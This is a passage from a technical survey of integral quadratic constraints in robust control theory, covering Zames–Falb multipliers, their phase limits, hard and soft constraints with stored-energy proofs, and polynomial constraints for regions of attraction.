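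A stack treats its components as unrelated, which can waste information. Suppose the same constant parameter, such as the mass of an aircraft, enters the equations in two places. Two separate constraints would also allow the masses to differ, so they describe a larger class. Treating the pair as one parameter that multiplies two signals avoids this, and the full matrices X and Y then give eight real numbers to choose per frequency instead of four. Similarly, Kao and Rantzer use both the output of a delay and its error in one test, and add constraints expressing that both come from the same delay.

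Robust control has long used the structured singular value, μ, to analyze linear uncertain components. It measures how small perturbations acting at separate places in the loop must be to guarantee stability. Computing μ exactly is hard, and the standard upper bounds are based on the stacked multipliers for unmodeled dynamics and constant parameters. IQCs also cover components that this theory does not, such as saturation.

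### Recent extensions of the catalogue

Most published constraints were first proved in continuous time. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* that these results carry over to discrete time, and they use the constraints to design controllers as well as to analyze them. Their algorithm can limit an output's peak instead of its energy. The peak is often more important when a machine must stay within physical limits. Design is harder than analysis because no convex method is known for the general case. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the multipliers and improving the controller, and it may miss the best solution.

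Recent work also relaxes the requirement of a time-invariant nominal system. In a linear parameter-varying (LPV) system, the matrices depend on quantities that the controller can measure during operation, such as airspeed. Wu (2026), in *IQC-Based Output-Feedback Control of LPV Systems with Time-Varying Input Delays*, designs controllers for such systems when commands arrive after a varying delay. The design problem is convex because the controller contains a copy of the delay, which requires measuring the delay in real time. Without that measurement, the problem is not convex. *State Feedback Control of State-Delayed LPV Systems using Dynamic IQCs* (2026) treats LPV systems whose delays act on the state.

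Both G and Δ can contain signals spread over space, such as the temperature along a rod. Talitckii, Seiler and Peet (2023), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints with Infinite-Dimensional Channels*, established stability conditions for such systems, including partial differential equations and delay equations. They rewrite the equations with integral operators in place of spatial derivatives and use a version of the KYP lemma whose condition is sufficient but not necessary. A test may therefore fail because of the lemma as well as the choice of multipliers.

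Lenssen, Talitckii and colleagues (2025), in *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs*, added multipliers for constant parameters, time-varying parameters and uncertain integral operators, and stacked them in the usual way. Their multipliers for constant and time-varying parameters have the same frequency-independent form, so the test cannot use the knowledge that a parameter is constant. For the spring, using that knowledge accounted for the difference between 0.199 and 1.

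In their first example this does not seem to matter. A rod of length L is held at zero temperature at one end and insulated at the other. Heat spreads with diffusion coefficient D, and a reaction produces heat at a rate λ times the temperature. The rod is stable if λ < D(π/2L)². Both coefficients are uncertain, and the researchers look for the smallest factor γ by which the uncertainty must shrink to guarantee stability. In three cases the formula gives 5.280, 0.1642 and 121.74. Treating the uncertainty as one unstructured block gives 5.423, 0.1808 and 134.36, so ignoring the structure raises γ by between 3% and 10%. In a fourth case no amount of shrinking guarantees stability, and the solver correctly finds no certificate.

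With the structured multipliers, the computed factors are 5.271, 0.1636 and 121.67, which are 0.06% to 0.4% below the exact values. A valid certificate cannot do better than the exact limit, so the difference probably comes from numerical error in the solver or rounding in the data. The close agreement supports the method, but a certificate this close to the limit needs an exact check.

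## Zames–Falb multipliers for monotone and slope-restricted nonlinearities

The constraint that proved the saturating loop stable for every positive gain comes from convexity. The arguments for parameters and delays do not apply to saturation, because they compare filtering before a linear component with filtering after it. O'Shea introduced convexity-based multipliers in the 1960s, and Zames and Falb treated them rigorously in 1968. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, writes that O'Shea did not get the mathematics quite right but deserves credit for the idea. Some recent papers call the multipliers O'Shea–Zames–Falb multipliers.

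### From convexity to a constraint

Let φ be a function that never decreases, with φ(0) = 0 and |φ(x)| at most a fixed multiple of |x|. Let F be its integral, starting from zero. Since the slope of F never decreases, F is convex and lies above each of its tangents:

F(b) ≥ F(a) + φ(a)(b − a).

Now set a = v(t) and b = v(t − τ), write u = φ(v), and integrate over all time:

∫ F(v(t − τ)) dt ≥ ∫ F(v(t)) dt + ∫ u(t)[v(t − τ) − v(t)] dt.

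The two integrals of F are equal, because shifting a signal in time does not change its total. This leaves

∫ u(t)v(t − τ) dt ≤ ∫ u(t)v(t) dt

for every shift τ, positive or negative. The output of φ correlates at least as well with its input as with any shifted copy of the input. Large values of u occur together with large values of v, and a shift can only break up these pairs. The integrals of F cancel only if φ stays the same over time, which matters below.

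Next, average over shifts. Choose weights w(τ) ≥ 0 that integrate to at most 1. Then

∫ u(t)[v(t) − ∫ w(τ)v(t − τ) dτ] dt ≥ 0.

The bracket is v passed through the filter M = 1 − W, where W has the impulse response w. The weights may include impulses, which correspond to pure delays, and they may extend to negative τ, in which case the filter uses future values of v. As an IQC, the constraint has Π = [0, M\*; M, 0]. (In the saturation example the filter acted on u instead of v, so 1 + H there is M\* here.)

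*On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (Khong and Su, 2020) shows that these constraints characterize monotonicity completely. A memoryless function φ that decreases somewhere must violate one of them. Suppose φ(a) < φ(b) although a > b, and let the input v alternate between a and b for a long time. A shift by one step then pairs the larger output with the larger input, which raises the correlation.

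If φ is odd, F is even, so we can also set b = −v(t − τ) without changing F(b). The correlation with a shifted copy then also cannot fall below −∫uv dt. The weights may therefore have any sign, as long as |w| integrates to at most 1. If φ is not assumed odd, the sign condition is necessary. Suppose φ is ReLU, whose output is zero for negative inputs, and v is 1 for one second and −10 for the next. Then ∫uv dt = 1, but the correlation with v shifted by one second is −10.

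### A finite slope bound

In most applications, the nonlinearity has slopes between 0 and some k. As v increases, neither ṽ = v − u/k nor u decreases, so u depends monotonically on ṽ. For the saturating amplifier with k = 1, ṽ is the part of the command that the amplifier fails to deliver. Plotted against ṽ, the output is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, with a jump at zero. F becomes |ṽ|, and the tangent inequality still holds because a line through the corner with a slope between −1 and 1 never rises above |ṽ|.

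Substituting ṽ for v in the constraint gives

Π = [0, M\*; M, −(2/k)Re M],

and the frequency test becomes

Re[M(jω)(1/k − G(jω))] > 0 at every frequency, with a margin.

Setting M = 1 gives the circle criterion. Any other M rotates the complex number 1/k − G(jω) by the phase of M(jω), and the test passes if the rotated number has a positive real part at every frequency ω. The magnitude of M affects only the margin.

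### Why noncausal multipliers help

The imaginary part of M is ∫w(τ) sin ωτ dτ. If w is nonnegative and M uses only past values, the imaginary part is positive at low frequencies, so M can only advance the phase there. If M instead uses only future values, it can only delay the phase there. The saturating loop needed a phase delay at low frequencies, and the multiplier that worked for it uses future values of v.

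*Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) compares several searches on six discrete-time plants. One is a scaled version of the loop yₙ₊₁ = 1.8yₙ − 0.81yₙ₋₁ + uₙ, which has a six-step oscillation with an odd function of slope 1.3575. The results below are in the original scale.

| Test | Class of φ | Largest certified slope |
|---|---|---|
| Circle criterion | any | 0.079 |
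| M uses only future values | odd | 0.150 |
| M uses only past values | odd | 1.244 |
| M uses both | any | 1.303 |
| M uses both | odd | 1.353 |

For another plant, the three searches for odd functions reach 0.48, 0.77 and 1.11. Part of the advantage probably comes from the search method, because the one-sided searches use a bound on the total weight that can be too conservative.

### Searching for M

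M must satisfy one condition on its impulse response and another on its frequency response. In discrete time, both fit into one semidefinite program (SDP). Carrasco and colleagues write M(z) = 1 + Σmᵢz⁻ⁱ, with finitely many shifts i in each direction. For a general monotone φ, the impulse-response condition is linear and requires every mᵢ to be at most zero and their sum to be greater than −1. For an odd φ, the condition is also linear once each mᵢ is written as the difference of two nonnegative unknowns, and the sum of all these unknowns must be less than 1.

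The KYP lemma handles the frequency condition once the noncausal terms are removed. Only the real part of M(1/k − G) matters, and zⁱ and z⁻ⁱ have the same real part on the unit circle, so one can replace each term that depends on the future with the corresponding past term. For a fixed k, this gives a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in the mᵢ and the usual matrix P, and bisection finds the largest k.

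In principle, finitely many shifts are enough. If some M with infinitely many shifts passes the test with a margin, dropping a tail of small enough total weight leaves at least half of that margin. In practice, the solver limits how many shifts are useful. For the loop in the table and odd φ, the certified slope peaks at 1.3525 with 28 shifts in each direction and falls to 1.3512 with 100, where P has 5,253 distinct entries. The family with 100 shifts includes the one with 28, so the drop can only be numerical error.

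Continuous time is harder, because the integral of |w| is not a linear function of a general filter's coefficients. Turner describes three ways around this:

- The user fixes the poles of M. With w(t) = ae⁻ᵗ for positive t and beᵗ for negative t, for example, the condition is a + b ≤ 1 with a and b nonnegative. This is exact, but the choice of poles is somewhat arbitrary, and Carrasco and colleagues add that large sets of such functions make the SDP ill-conditioned.
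- The solver chooses the poles, usually for an M of the same order as the plant. This requires an upper bound on the integral of |w|, which is extremely conservative in some cases.
- M consists of pure delays. The condition on the weights is then exact again, but M is no longer a ratio of polynomials.

Carrasco and colleagues propose a shortcut for the last option. They sample the plant, run the discrete-time search, and replace each i-step shift with a delay of i sampling periods. The resulting M satisfies the impulse-response condition, so only the frequency test on the original plant remains. In 2021, Turner considered it undecided which approach is best.

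### Many copies of one nonlinearity

A neural network applies the same function φ to many signals, uᵢ = φ(vᵢ) for i = 1, …, m. The tangent inequality F(vⱼ) ≥ F(vᵢ) + uᵢ(vⱼ − vᵢ) also holds between two copies of φ at the same instant, so no time shift is needed.

Let M now be a constant m × m matrix whose off-diagonal entries are at most zero, and let rᵢ and cᵢ be the sums of its ith row and column. Multiplying the tangent inequalities by the numbers −Mᵢⱼ and adding them up gives

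uᵀMv ≥ Σ [rᵢ(uᵢvᵢ − F(vᵢ)) + cᵢF(vᵢ)].

Both F(vᵢ) and uᵢvᵢ − F(vᵢ) are nonnegative, so uᵀMv ≥ 0 whenever all row and column sums are nonnegative. Such a matrix is called doubly hyperdominant. If φ is odd, the off-diagonal entries may have any sign, provided each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, and likewise for its column. For slopes up to k, v − u/k again replaces v.

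With a hundred copies, M has 10,000 entries to choose, whereas separate sector constraints would leave only the 100 on the diagonal. The dynamic multiplier has the same structure because, in discrete time, each sample of a signal is the input to its own copy of φ. M is then an infinite doubly hyperdominant matrix whose entries depend only on i − j. Kharitenko notes that for finitely many samples, the doubly hyperdominant matrices are the largest class for which uᵀMv ≥ 0 holds for every monotone φ. A stronger constraint must therefore include terms in v alone or u alone.

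*Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) uses the constant matrix M in an LMI. If the LMI has no solution, its dual problem does. When the dual solution has rank one and meets a sign condition, it gives a nonzero state and a function φ, with slopes between 0 and 1, that holds the loop at that state forever. In that case the failed test proves that the loop is not absolutely stable.

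### Loops that no such multiplier can certify

If a loop is stable for every constant gain from 0 to k, the phase of 1/k − G stays strictly between −180 and 180 degrees, so a rotation of less than 90 degrees at each frequency would be enough to make its real part positive. M can have any phase between −90 and 90 degrees at a single frequency, but its phases at different frequencies can't be chosen independently. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (Wang, Carrasco and Heath, 2017) points out that if they could, the test would prove Kalman's conjecture, which is false.

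In discrete time, the phase of M is limited even at a single frequency. A wave that repeats every three steps has only three distinct shifted copies, so at its frequency M is a nonnegative combination of 1, 1 − e^(j120°) and 1 − e^(−j120°), whose phases are 0, −30 and 30 degrees. No M for general monotone functions can therefore rotate this wave by more than 30 degrees. For a wave that repeats every b steps, the limit is 90(1 − 2/b) degrees. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025) also uses this bound.

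For the plant (2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z) in negative feedback, G is minus this transfer function. At the three-step frequency and k = 1, the phase of 1/k − G is about −132 degrees. M would have to rotate it by at least 42 degrees, but can rotate it by at most 30, so no M works. The required rotation falls to 30 degrees at k = 0.9115, the largest slope that Carrasco and colleagues' search certifies. This limit is exact, because at larger slopes the construction of periodic counterexamples yields a three-step oscillation. For odd functions, the search certifies slopes up to 1.0869, just below the linear limit of 1.0870.

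Wang and colleagues derive a limit for whole bands of frequencies. Every M is a weighted mixture of pure shifts, so over any band, the ratio of M's average imaginary part to its average real part cannot exceed the best ratio that a single shift achieves. For the loop in the table above, this rules out every M for general monotone functions at slopes above 1.4603. This bound is a much better benchmark for a search than the limit of 3.61 that constant gains would suggest.

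In continuous time, the phase of M has no limit below 90 degrees on a single band, because a short enough delay brings it close to 90 degrees over as wide a band as one likes. But M cannot combine a large phase advance in one band with a large phase lag in another. For the bands from 1.6 to 2.25 and from 3.36 to 4.725, the advance and the lag cannot both exceed 31 degrees, or 56 degrees if φ is odd. Megretski discovered this kind of limit but gave 31 degrees for odd φ as well. Wang and colleagues disproved that with the multiplier M(jω) = 1 + 0.9e^(jω).

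Plants up to third order never need both rotations, which fits the fact that Kalman's conjecture holds for them, but a fourth-order plant can. O'Shea studied s²/(s² + 2ξs + 1)² in negative feedback and found a multiplier for every k if the damping ξ exceeds 0.5. At ξ = 0.25 and very large k, M would need a phase delay of almost 88 degrees at low frequencies and an equal advance at high ones, both slightly above the 87.8-degree limit for general monotone functions. Wang and colleagues simulated this plant with an asymmetric saturation of slope 1,000, and the loop did not appear to settle after a 20-second input, though it did with symmetric saturations.

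### Bounded gain without bounded incremental gain

A loop that passes the test has a finite gain, but two nearly equal inputs may still lead to very different outputs. Bounding the incremental gain would mean applying the constraint to the differences between two solutions, v₁ − v₂ and φ(v₁) − φ(v₂). The function that relates these differences depends on v₂(t), so it changes with time, and the integrals of F no longer cancel. Only the slope bound at each instant still holds, and it gives the circle criterion again.

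Zames argued in 1966 that a proper definition of stability should rule out critical sensitivity to small changes such as noise. The definition that he and Falb used two years later does not rule it out. In 2004, Fromion and Safonov gave an example of a loop that is stable under the later definition but still has this sensitivity. The loop contains the plant 909/((s² + 0.1s + 1)(s + 100)) in negative feedback with a function of slope at most 1, and the multiplier (1 + 9s)/(1 + 10⁻⁶s) certifies its stability. When the input is sin 2t, the loop has two periodic responses, and the initial state determines which one it approaches.

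Heath and colleagues reproduced this with ordinary saturation, where only one of the two responses reaches the saturation limit. They then replaced the saturation with a dead zone, which outputs zero for small inputs and follows larger ones at a constant offset. Some of the responses were now subharmonics, repeating only every three periods of the input.

They also studied the discrete-time plant g(2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z) in feedback with a nonlinearity φ that has slopes up to 1. The bounds below are on the gain from a disturbance at the input of φ to the output of φ.

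| g | Gain bound, any φ | Gain bound, odd φ | Unique response proved for inputs of period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.76 | 3.39 | yes |
| 0.7 | 5.73 | 4.69 | yes |
| 0.8 | 10.96 | 7.07 | no |
| 0.9 | 121.28 | 12.42 | no |
| 1.0 | none | 31.74 | no |

With a dead zone and an input that repeats every five steps, the output at g = 0.7 settles into a five-step cycle. At g = 0.9 it does not appear to settle. Most of the output repeats every 40 steps, but an irregular part about a thousandth of the size persisted through a million simulated steps. The estimated Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighboring solutions separate, was 0.012 per step, and a positive value indicates chaos. This is numerical evidence from one loop, without a proof, but the two coexisting responses in the earlier example are enough to show that a certified loop can behave this way.

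### Noise, constant inputs and periodic inputs

Heath and colleagues argue that a loop can be insensitive to noise without having a finite incremental gain. Because the loop is causal and has a certified gain h, its output energy up to any time T is at most h² times its input energy up to T. Dividing by T and letting T grow gives the same bound for average power. Weak noise that goes on forever therefore produces an output of low power, provided that all other inputs have finite energy.

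A constant input moves the loop to a new equilibrium. Measured from there, the nonlinearity is φ(v + v̄) − φ(v̄), where v̄ is the constant value of v at that equilibrium. This function has the same slope limits as φ, so the same M and the same gain bound apply. The steady state is unique, and weak noise causes only low-power deviations from it. But the shifted function is generally not odd, even if φ is. The argument therefore fails for multipliers that rely on oddness, which are the only ones that exist at g = 1. In simulations of that loop with saturation and a constant input, the response was critically sensitive to small changes.

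Periodic inputs need a narrower class of multipliers, which Altshuller introduced. When signals are measured as deviations from a periodic solution, the nonlinearity changes with time but repeats with the input's period T. The integrals of F then still cancel for shifts by T, 2T and so on, and M may use only these shifts. If such an M passes the test and a solution with period T exists, every other solution converges to it. Altshuller assumed that a periodic solution exists. Heath and colleagues found no proof of this in the literature and gave one for finite-dimensional plants and some with delays, assuming a slope-restricted φ and a sufficiently smooth input.

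When the constant 909 in Fromion and Safonov's plant is reduced to 50, an Altshuller multiplier proves a unique response for every period from π to 1.08π. If the constant is above 73.37, no such multiplier exists for period π. The circle criterion covers every input, but it works only for constants up to 20.77. Altshuller's multipliers cannot replace the circle criterion when the period T is unknown. At the frequency π/T, shifting a sinusoid by T only reverses its sign, so the multiplier M is real there and cannot rotate 1/k − G in the complex plane. If suitable multipliers existed for every T, 1/k − G would need no rotation at any frequency, and the circle criterion would already hold.

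## Time-domain proofs: hard constraints, soft constraints and stored energy

The proof of the Zames–Falb constraint cancels two integrals of F, which works only because both run over all time. Up to a finite time T, they may differ. This matters for proofs based on stored energy, which follow a trajectory through time and so depend on the constraint's integral from 0 to T.

An IQC is hard if its running total is nonnegative for every T, and soft if this is certain only for the total over infinite time. The sector constraint is hard because u(v − u) is never negative. Popov's constraint is the standard example of a soft IQC. Let u = φ(v), with φ in the sector [0, 1] and v(0) = 0. Then

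∫₀ᵀ uv̇ dt = Φ(v(T)),

where Φ is the integral of φ and lies between 0 and v²/2. The running total is bounded below by zero, but it equals zero only when Φ(v(T)) does, for example when v has returned to zero. A positive multiple of this integral therefore gives a hard constraint. But Megretski and Rantzer's saturating loop needs a negative multiple, −2λuv̇ with λ ≈ 0.112, whose running total is −2λΦ(v(T)). When v = 3, for example, Φ is 2.5 and the total is −0.56.

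### The dissipation theorem

Constraints with memory need a filter, so we factor the multiplier as Π = Ψ\*MΨ, where M is now a constant symmetric matrix and Ψ is a stable filter with inputs v and u. The filter has output y and state ξ, with ξ(0) = 0. By Parseval's theorem, the IQC becomes ∫₀^∞ yᵀMy dt ≥ 0.

Let d be a disturbance and z the output whose size matters. A storage function V assigns a nonnegative number to each joint state x of G and Ψ, with V(0) = 0. Suppose that for some w ≥ 0 and γ > 0

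V̇ + w·yᵀMy ≤ γ²|d|² − |z|²

for all values of x, u and d. The left side treats u as a free signal, so one can check the inequality without a model of Δ. Pfifer and Seiler prove that if the loop is well-posed and the IQC is hard, the gain from d to z is at most γ. For a loop that starts at rest, integrating the inequality gives

V(x(T)) + w∫₀ᵀ yᵀMy dt + ∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ²∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt.

The first two terms are nonnegative, so dropping them leaves the gain bound. If d includes every disturbance and z includes every signal that passes between G and Δ, the loop is also stable in Megretski and Rantzer's sense.

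As an example, let ẋ = −x + u/2 + d with v = z = x, and let Δ be any causal component with gain at most 1. Its constraint, ∫(v² − u²) dt ≥ 0, is hard. With V = 2x², w = 1 and γ = 2,

V̇ + v² − u² + z² − 4d² = −(x − u)² − (x − 2d)² ≤ 0,

so the gain is at most 2. No smaller bound is possible, because with u = v a constant disturbance d eventually produces x = 2d.

This proof does not use the homotopy, so the loop must be well-posed, and Δ must satisfy the IQC, only at τ = 1. Seiler, Packard and Balas, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, add that the theorem does not even require G to be stable. (If the class includes Δ = 0, however, an unstable G cannot satisfy the inequality.)

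For a soft constraint, the second term in the integrated inequality can be negative, so the energy of z may exceed the bound. Letting T go to infinity would solve this if the signals were known to have finite energy, but that is what the proof must establish. V = xᵀPx in the first term can also be negative, because the KYP lemma does not restrict the sign of P.

### Making a constraint hard by choosing the filter

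Many pairs of Ψ and M give the same multiplier Π. Seiler and colleagues observed that a multiplier can be hard with one factorization and soft with another.

The bound on Δ's gain illustrates this. With no filter, its running total is the integral of v² − u², which is never negative. Now pass both v and u through the filter (s − 1)/(s + 1) from Rantzer and Megretski's unstable example, which leaves Π the same. Its state obeys ξ̇ = −ξ + v and its output is v − 2ξ, whose square equals v² minus the derivative of 2ξ². The running total is therefore

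∫₀ᵀ (v² − u²) dt − 2ξᵥ(T)² + 2ξᵤ(T)²,

where ξᵥ and ξᵤ are the states of the two copies of the filter. Suppose v = 1 and Δ passes it on unchanged until t = 0.69 and then reverses its sign. At t = 1.10, v and u have the same energy and ξᵤ is zero, but ξᵥ is ⅔, so the running total is −0.89.

Seiler and colleagues prove that a hard factorization exists if Π₁₁ is positive and Π₂₂ is negative at every frequency, both with a margin. They choose M = [1, 0; 0, −1] and a filter whose first output, y₁, depends only on v. The running total is then the energy of y₁ minus the energy of the second output, y₂. To show that this total is nonnegative at time T, they change v after T so that y₁ is zero from then on. This takes only finite energy because the filter from v to y₁ has a stable inverse. The change does not affect anything before T because Δ and the filter are causal. After T, only −y₂² contributes,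 so the total cannot increase. The final total is nonnegative by the IQC, so the total at T must be too.

The filter (s − 1)/(s + 1) has no stable inverse. To hold its output at zero, v would have to grow like eᵗ.

The storage matrix P must also be positive. Scherer and Veenman (2018) report in *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* that Seiler later proved P is positive when the whole filter Ψ, not just the part from v to y₁, is square and has a stable inverse. Control theorists call a factorization of Π with such a filter a J-spectral factorization. The same sign conditions on Π guarantee that it exists, and one computes it by solving a Riccati equation.

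Many common multipliers satisfy the sign conditions with no margin. For example, the Zames–Falb multiplier has Π₁₁ = 0. To create the margins, we can use the fact that if Δ has gain g, it also satisfies the IQC with the multiplier [g² + 1, 0; 0, −1]. Adding a small enough multiple of this to Π creates both margins and uses only part of G's margin in the frequency test. According to Seiler and colleagues, this works for all the constraints in Megretski and Rantzer's list except those for certain sector-bounded nonlinearities and for parameters confined to a polytope.

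*Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that the soft and hard forms are equivalent if Π is constant and meets the sign conditions with a margin. Multipliers with memory need more care. *Robust control synthesis for uncertain linear systems with input saturation* (2026) constructs hard factorizations for a dead zone and uses them to design controllers.

### Terminal costs

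Scherer and Veenman keep the original filter and correct the running total instead. They say that Δ satisfies a finite-horizon IQC with terminal cost Z if

∫₀ᵀ yᵀMy dt + ξ(T)ᵀZξ(T) ≥ 0 for every T > 0.

Z is a symmetric matrix of any sign. In the gain example, the terminal cost 2ξᵥ² − 2ξᵤ² cancels the filter's effect and restores the integral of v² − u².

The loop is stable if the KYP inequality has a solution P that is positive definite after Z is subtracted from the block belonging to the filter state. The proof adds up the storage inequality along the trajectory, as before, and subtracts the terminal-cost inequality. This bounds the sum of a positive function of the state and the energy of the output by a multiple of the disturbance's energy. The argument doesn't require G or Δ to be stable or the loop to be well-posed, and it applies to every response that exists.

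Popov's constraint for the saturating loop shows what the condition means. Since Φ(v) is at most v²/2, adding λv(T)² to −2λΦ(v(T)) makes the total nonnegative. Here v serves as the filter state, because Megretski and Rantzer put the filter 1/(s + 1) in front of φ. The theorem then requires xᵀPx − λv² to be positive for every nonzero state x of the plant. To check this, replace φ with a constant gain of 1, so that u = v. The sector term vanishes, and the LMI implies that xᵀPx − λv² decreases along every nonzero solution of the resulting linear loop. Since that loop is stable, the expression must be positive. It follows that

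xᵀPx − 2λΦ(v)

is positive too. With the actual saturation it decreases along every nonzero trajectory, so it is a Lyapunov function. Lur'e and Postnikov's functions have the same form, a quadratic plus an integral of the nonlinearity.

Terminal costs also cover Megretski and Rantzer's theorem in full generality, including multipliers for which Π₂₂ is positive at some frequencies. Under the assumptions of that theorem, Scherer and Veenman prove that a single Riccati equation gives a Z that works with every solution P. If Π₂₂ is never positive, the proof needs no intermediate loops. Otherwise, it still uses a homotopy, but in discrete steps. The first step replaces Δ with ρᵏΔ, where ρ is slightly below 1 and k is large enough for the small-gain theorem to apply. Stability of each loop then yields the terminal-cost inequality for the next, in which k is smaller by one, until k reaches zero.

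Khong and Lanzon (2024) point out that this link between soft IQCs and stored energy requires one of the two components to be linear and time-invariant, and the multiplier to be a ratio of polynomials.

### Initial states and peaks

Both the dissipation theorem and the frequency-domain theorem assume a loop at rest, but a storage function also applies to a loop that starts elsewhere. Take the saturating loop with k = 10 and the Zames–Falb constraint that proved it stable,

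∫ 2(v − u)(u − 0.9ξ) dt ≥ 0, with ξ̇ = −ξ + u and ξ(0) = 0.

Because ξ is a weighted average of past outputs, it stays between −1 and 1. The difference v − u is zero unless the amplifier is saturated. When it is saturated, u is 1 or −1, and both v − u and u − 0.9ξ have the same sign as u. The integrand is therefore never negative, although the corresponding multiplier is noncausal. Replacing u by v makes the integrand zero and the loop linear and stable, which again proves that P is positive definite. So the quadratic function V of the three plant states and ξ decreases until the loop comes to rest, whatever the plant's initial state. Megretski and Rantzer's equivalence between bounded response and exponential stability also implies convergence for this loop, but V additionally bounds how far the state can move as it converges.

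For more general monotone functions φ, the stored energy need not be quadratic. Let F be the integral of φ and ξ̇ = −ξ + v. Monotonicity implies

(d/dt) F(ξ) = φ(ξ)(v − ξ) ≤ φ(v)(v − ξ).

Integrating from ξ(0) = 0 gives ∫₀ᵀ u(v − ξ) dt ≥ F(ξ(T)) ≥ 0, which is a Zames–Falb constraint in hard form. *Feedback Stability Analysis via Dissipativity with Dynamic Supply Rates* (Khong, Chen and Lanzon, 2022) uses this storage function, with an added sector term, to illustrate a more general theory. The theory allows both components to be nonlinear and gives each its own auxiliary filter, which may be unstable. If the two dissipation inequalities match and suitable strictness conditions hold, the loop's state converges to equilibrium.

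Because the inequalities hold at each finite T, they can also bound the state at a given moment. For a four-state system with a constant parameter between −0.6 and 5 and disturbances of energy at most 1, Scherer and Veenman compute an ellipse that the two-dimensional output never leaves. Multipliers with more memory give smaller ellipses. The smallest is tight, since five worst-case disturbances drive the output to its boundary at five different points. In this example they replace the Riccati equation with a convex condition, so a solver can choose Z and the multiplier together.

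Schwenkel and colleagues use terminal costs to derive peak bounds for disturbances with either limited energy or limited peak. Before their work in 2025, there were no continuous-time IQC results for disturbances with limited peak.

Requiring hard IQCs and a nonnegative storage function can be a drawback in computations, because the best factorization depends on multiplier weights that the solver has not yet found. Engineers can factor each basis multiplier in advance and require P to be nonnegative, but this excludes some valid certificates. *Robustness analysis of uncertain discrete time systems* (Hu, Lacerda and Seiler, 2017) gives a modified dissipation inequality with neither requirement and uses the J-spectral factorization only in the proof. This approach handles nonzero initial states directly because it includes the internal states of the uncertain system. *Less Conservative Robustness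 Analysis of Linear Parameter Varying Systems* (Pfifer and Seiler) addresses the same problem for linear parameter-varying (LPV) systems.

### Nonlinear and time-varying nominal systems

The frequency test requires a linear, time-invariant G, but the dissipation inequality does not. If G is an LPV system, one matrix P must satisfy the LMI at every parameter value, though engineers usually check only a grid of values. If G is a polynomial differential equation and V is a polynomial, the dissipation inequality requires a certain polynomial to be nonnegative. Sum-of-squares programming replaces this with the stronger requirement that the polynomial be a sum of squares of polynomials, which an SDP can check.

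Pfifer and Seiler tested this on a two-state loop with a constant delay and quadratic and cubic terms. Without these terms, the loop is stable for delays up to 2.05 seconds. The two standard disks for the delay error certify stability only up to 0.06 seconds, but replacing one of them with a smaller disk raises this to 1.96 seconds. With the nonlinear terms included, the method certifies stability up to 1.09 seconds. The true limit for the nonlinear loop can't exceed 2.05 seconds, because small signals obey the linear equations. The search took 5.2 seconds to run, but running time grows quickly with the size of the problem. In 2015, Pfifer and Seiler put the practical limit at roughly cubic equations with seven to ten states, including those of the filter.

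They also analyzed a milling cutter whose dynamics vary with the angle of the blade. For stiffer cuts, the smaller disk certified longer delays than a published method based on Lyapunov functionals and about the same delays as an improved version of that method.

### From quadratic to polynomial constraints

Once the search uses polynomials, the constraint no longer has to be quadratic. Seiler and colleagues suggested this extension and noted that it loses the connection to the frequency test. *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak, 2026) develops it by replacing yᵀMy with a polynomial whose running total must be nonnegative at every finite time. The filter can be polynomial too. A hard IQC is a special case of this constraint.

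For u = tanh(v), one of their constraints is

(v − u³ − u)(u³/6 + u − v) ≥ 0,

which for positive v means that v lies between u + u³/6 and u + u³. It holds for |v| up to about 1.79. On the same range, tanh lies in the sector [0.53, 1]. At v = 0.5, where the true output is 0.46, the sector allows any u from 0.26 to 0.50, but the polynomial allows only 0.42 to 0.48.

Junnarkar and colleagues also convert existing IQCs into polynomial constraints. They choose two polynomials, h₁(v, u) and h₂(v, u), whose values serve as the input and output of a new component. The map from v to h₁(v, Δ(v)) must be invertible, so that this component is well defined. If the new component satisfies a hard IQC, substituting h₁ and h₂ into that IQC gives a polynomial constraint on Δ. For example, h₁ = v − u/2 and h₂ = v − 3u/2 turn tanh into a function in the sector [−1, 1]. The constraint h₁² − h₂² ≥ 0 simplifies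 to 2u(v − u) ≥ 0, the usual sector constraint. Higher-degree polynomials can give tighter constraints.

Their application is the region of attraction, which is the basin of the equilibrium. Let p(v, u) ≥ 0 be a constraint that holds at every instant, and look for a positive definite V, a nonnegative polynomial s and a number ε > 0 with

V̇ + s·p(v, u) ≤ −ε|x|²

wherever V ≤ c. If the set V ≤ c is bounded and lies where the constraint is valid, every trajectory that starts in it stays there and converges to equilibrium. The search alternates between improving V and improving the multiplier that restricts the inequality to this set, because the two unknowns multiply each other.

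In the first example, a controller drives three integrators in a row through an actuator that saturates like tanh. The best sector constraint, valid for commands up to 2.1, certifies a region of volume 153.7. Two sixth-degree polynomials, valid for commands up to 4, certify a region of volume 519.7, which is 3.4 times as large. The computation took 309 seconds, compared with 265 for the sector constraint.

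The second system is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₂ + exp(x₁) − 1, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The system has another equilibrium near (1.26, 1.26), which the region around the origin cannot include. The sector constraint certifies an area of 1.16 after 15 iterations, and further iterations did not enlarge it. The polynomial constraint certifies 5.99 after 15 iterations and 25.6 after 100, which took 27 minutes. Junnarkar and colleagues describe the increase from 1.16 to 25.6 as 16-fold, but these areas imply a factor of 22.

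Junnarkar and colleagues fitted the sixth-degree constraints at sample points and then used a root finder to look for violations between them. The certificates therefore depend on that search as well as on the SDP solver. The SDP still grows combinatorially with the number of states. Both examples use constraints without memory, and they leave converting Zames–Falb multipliers to future work.

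## When a failed test implies instability: exactness theorems and counterexamples

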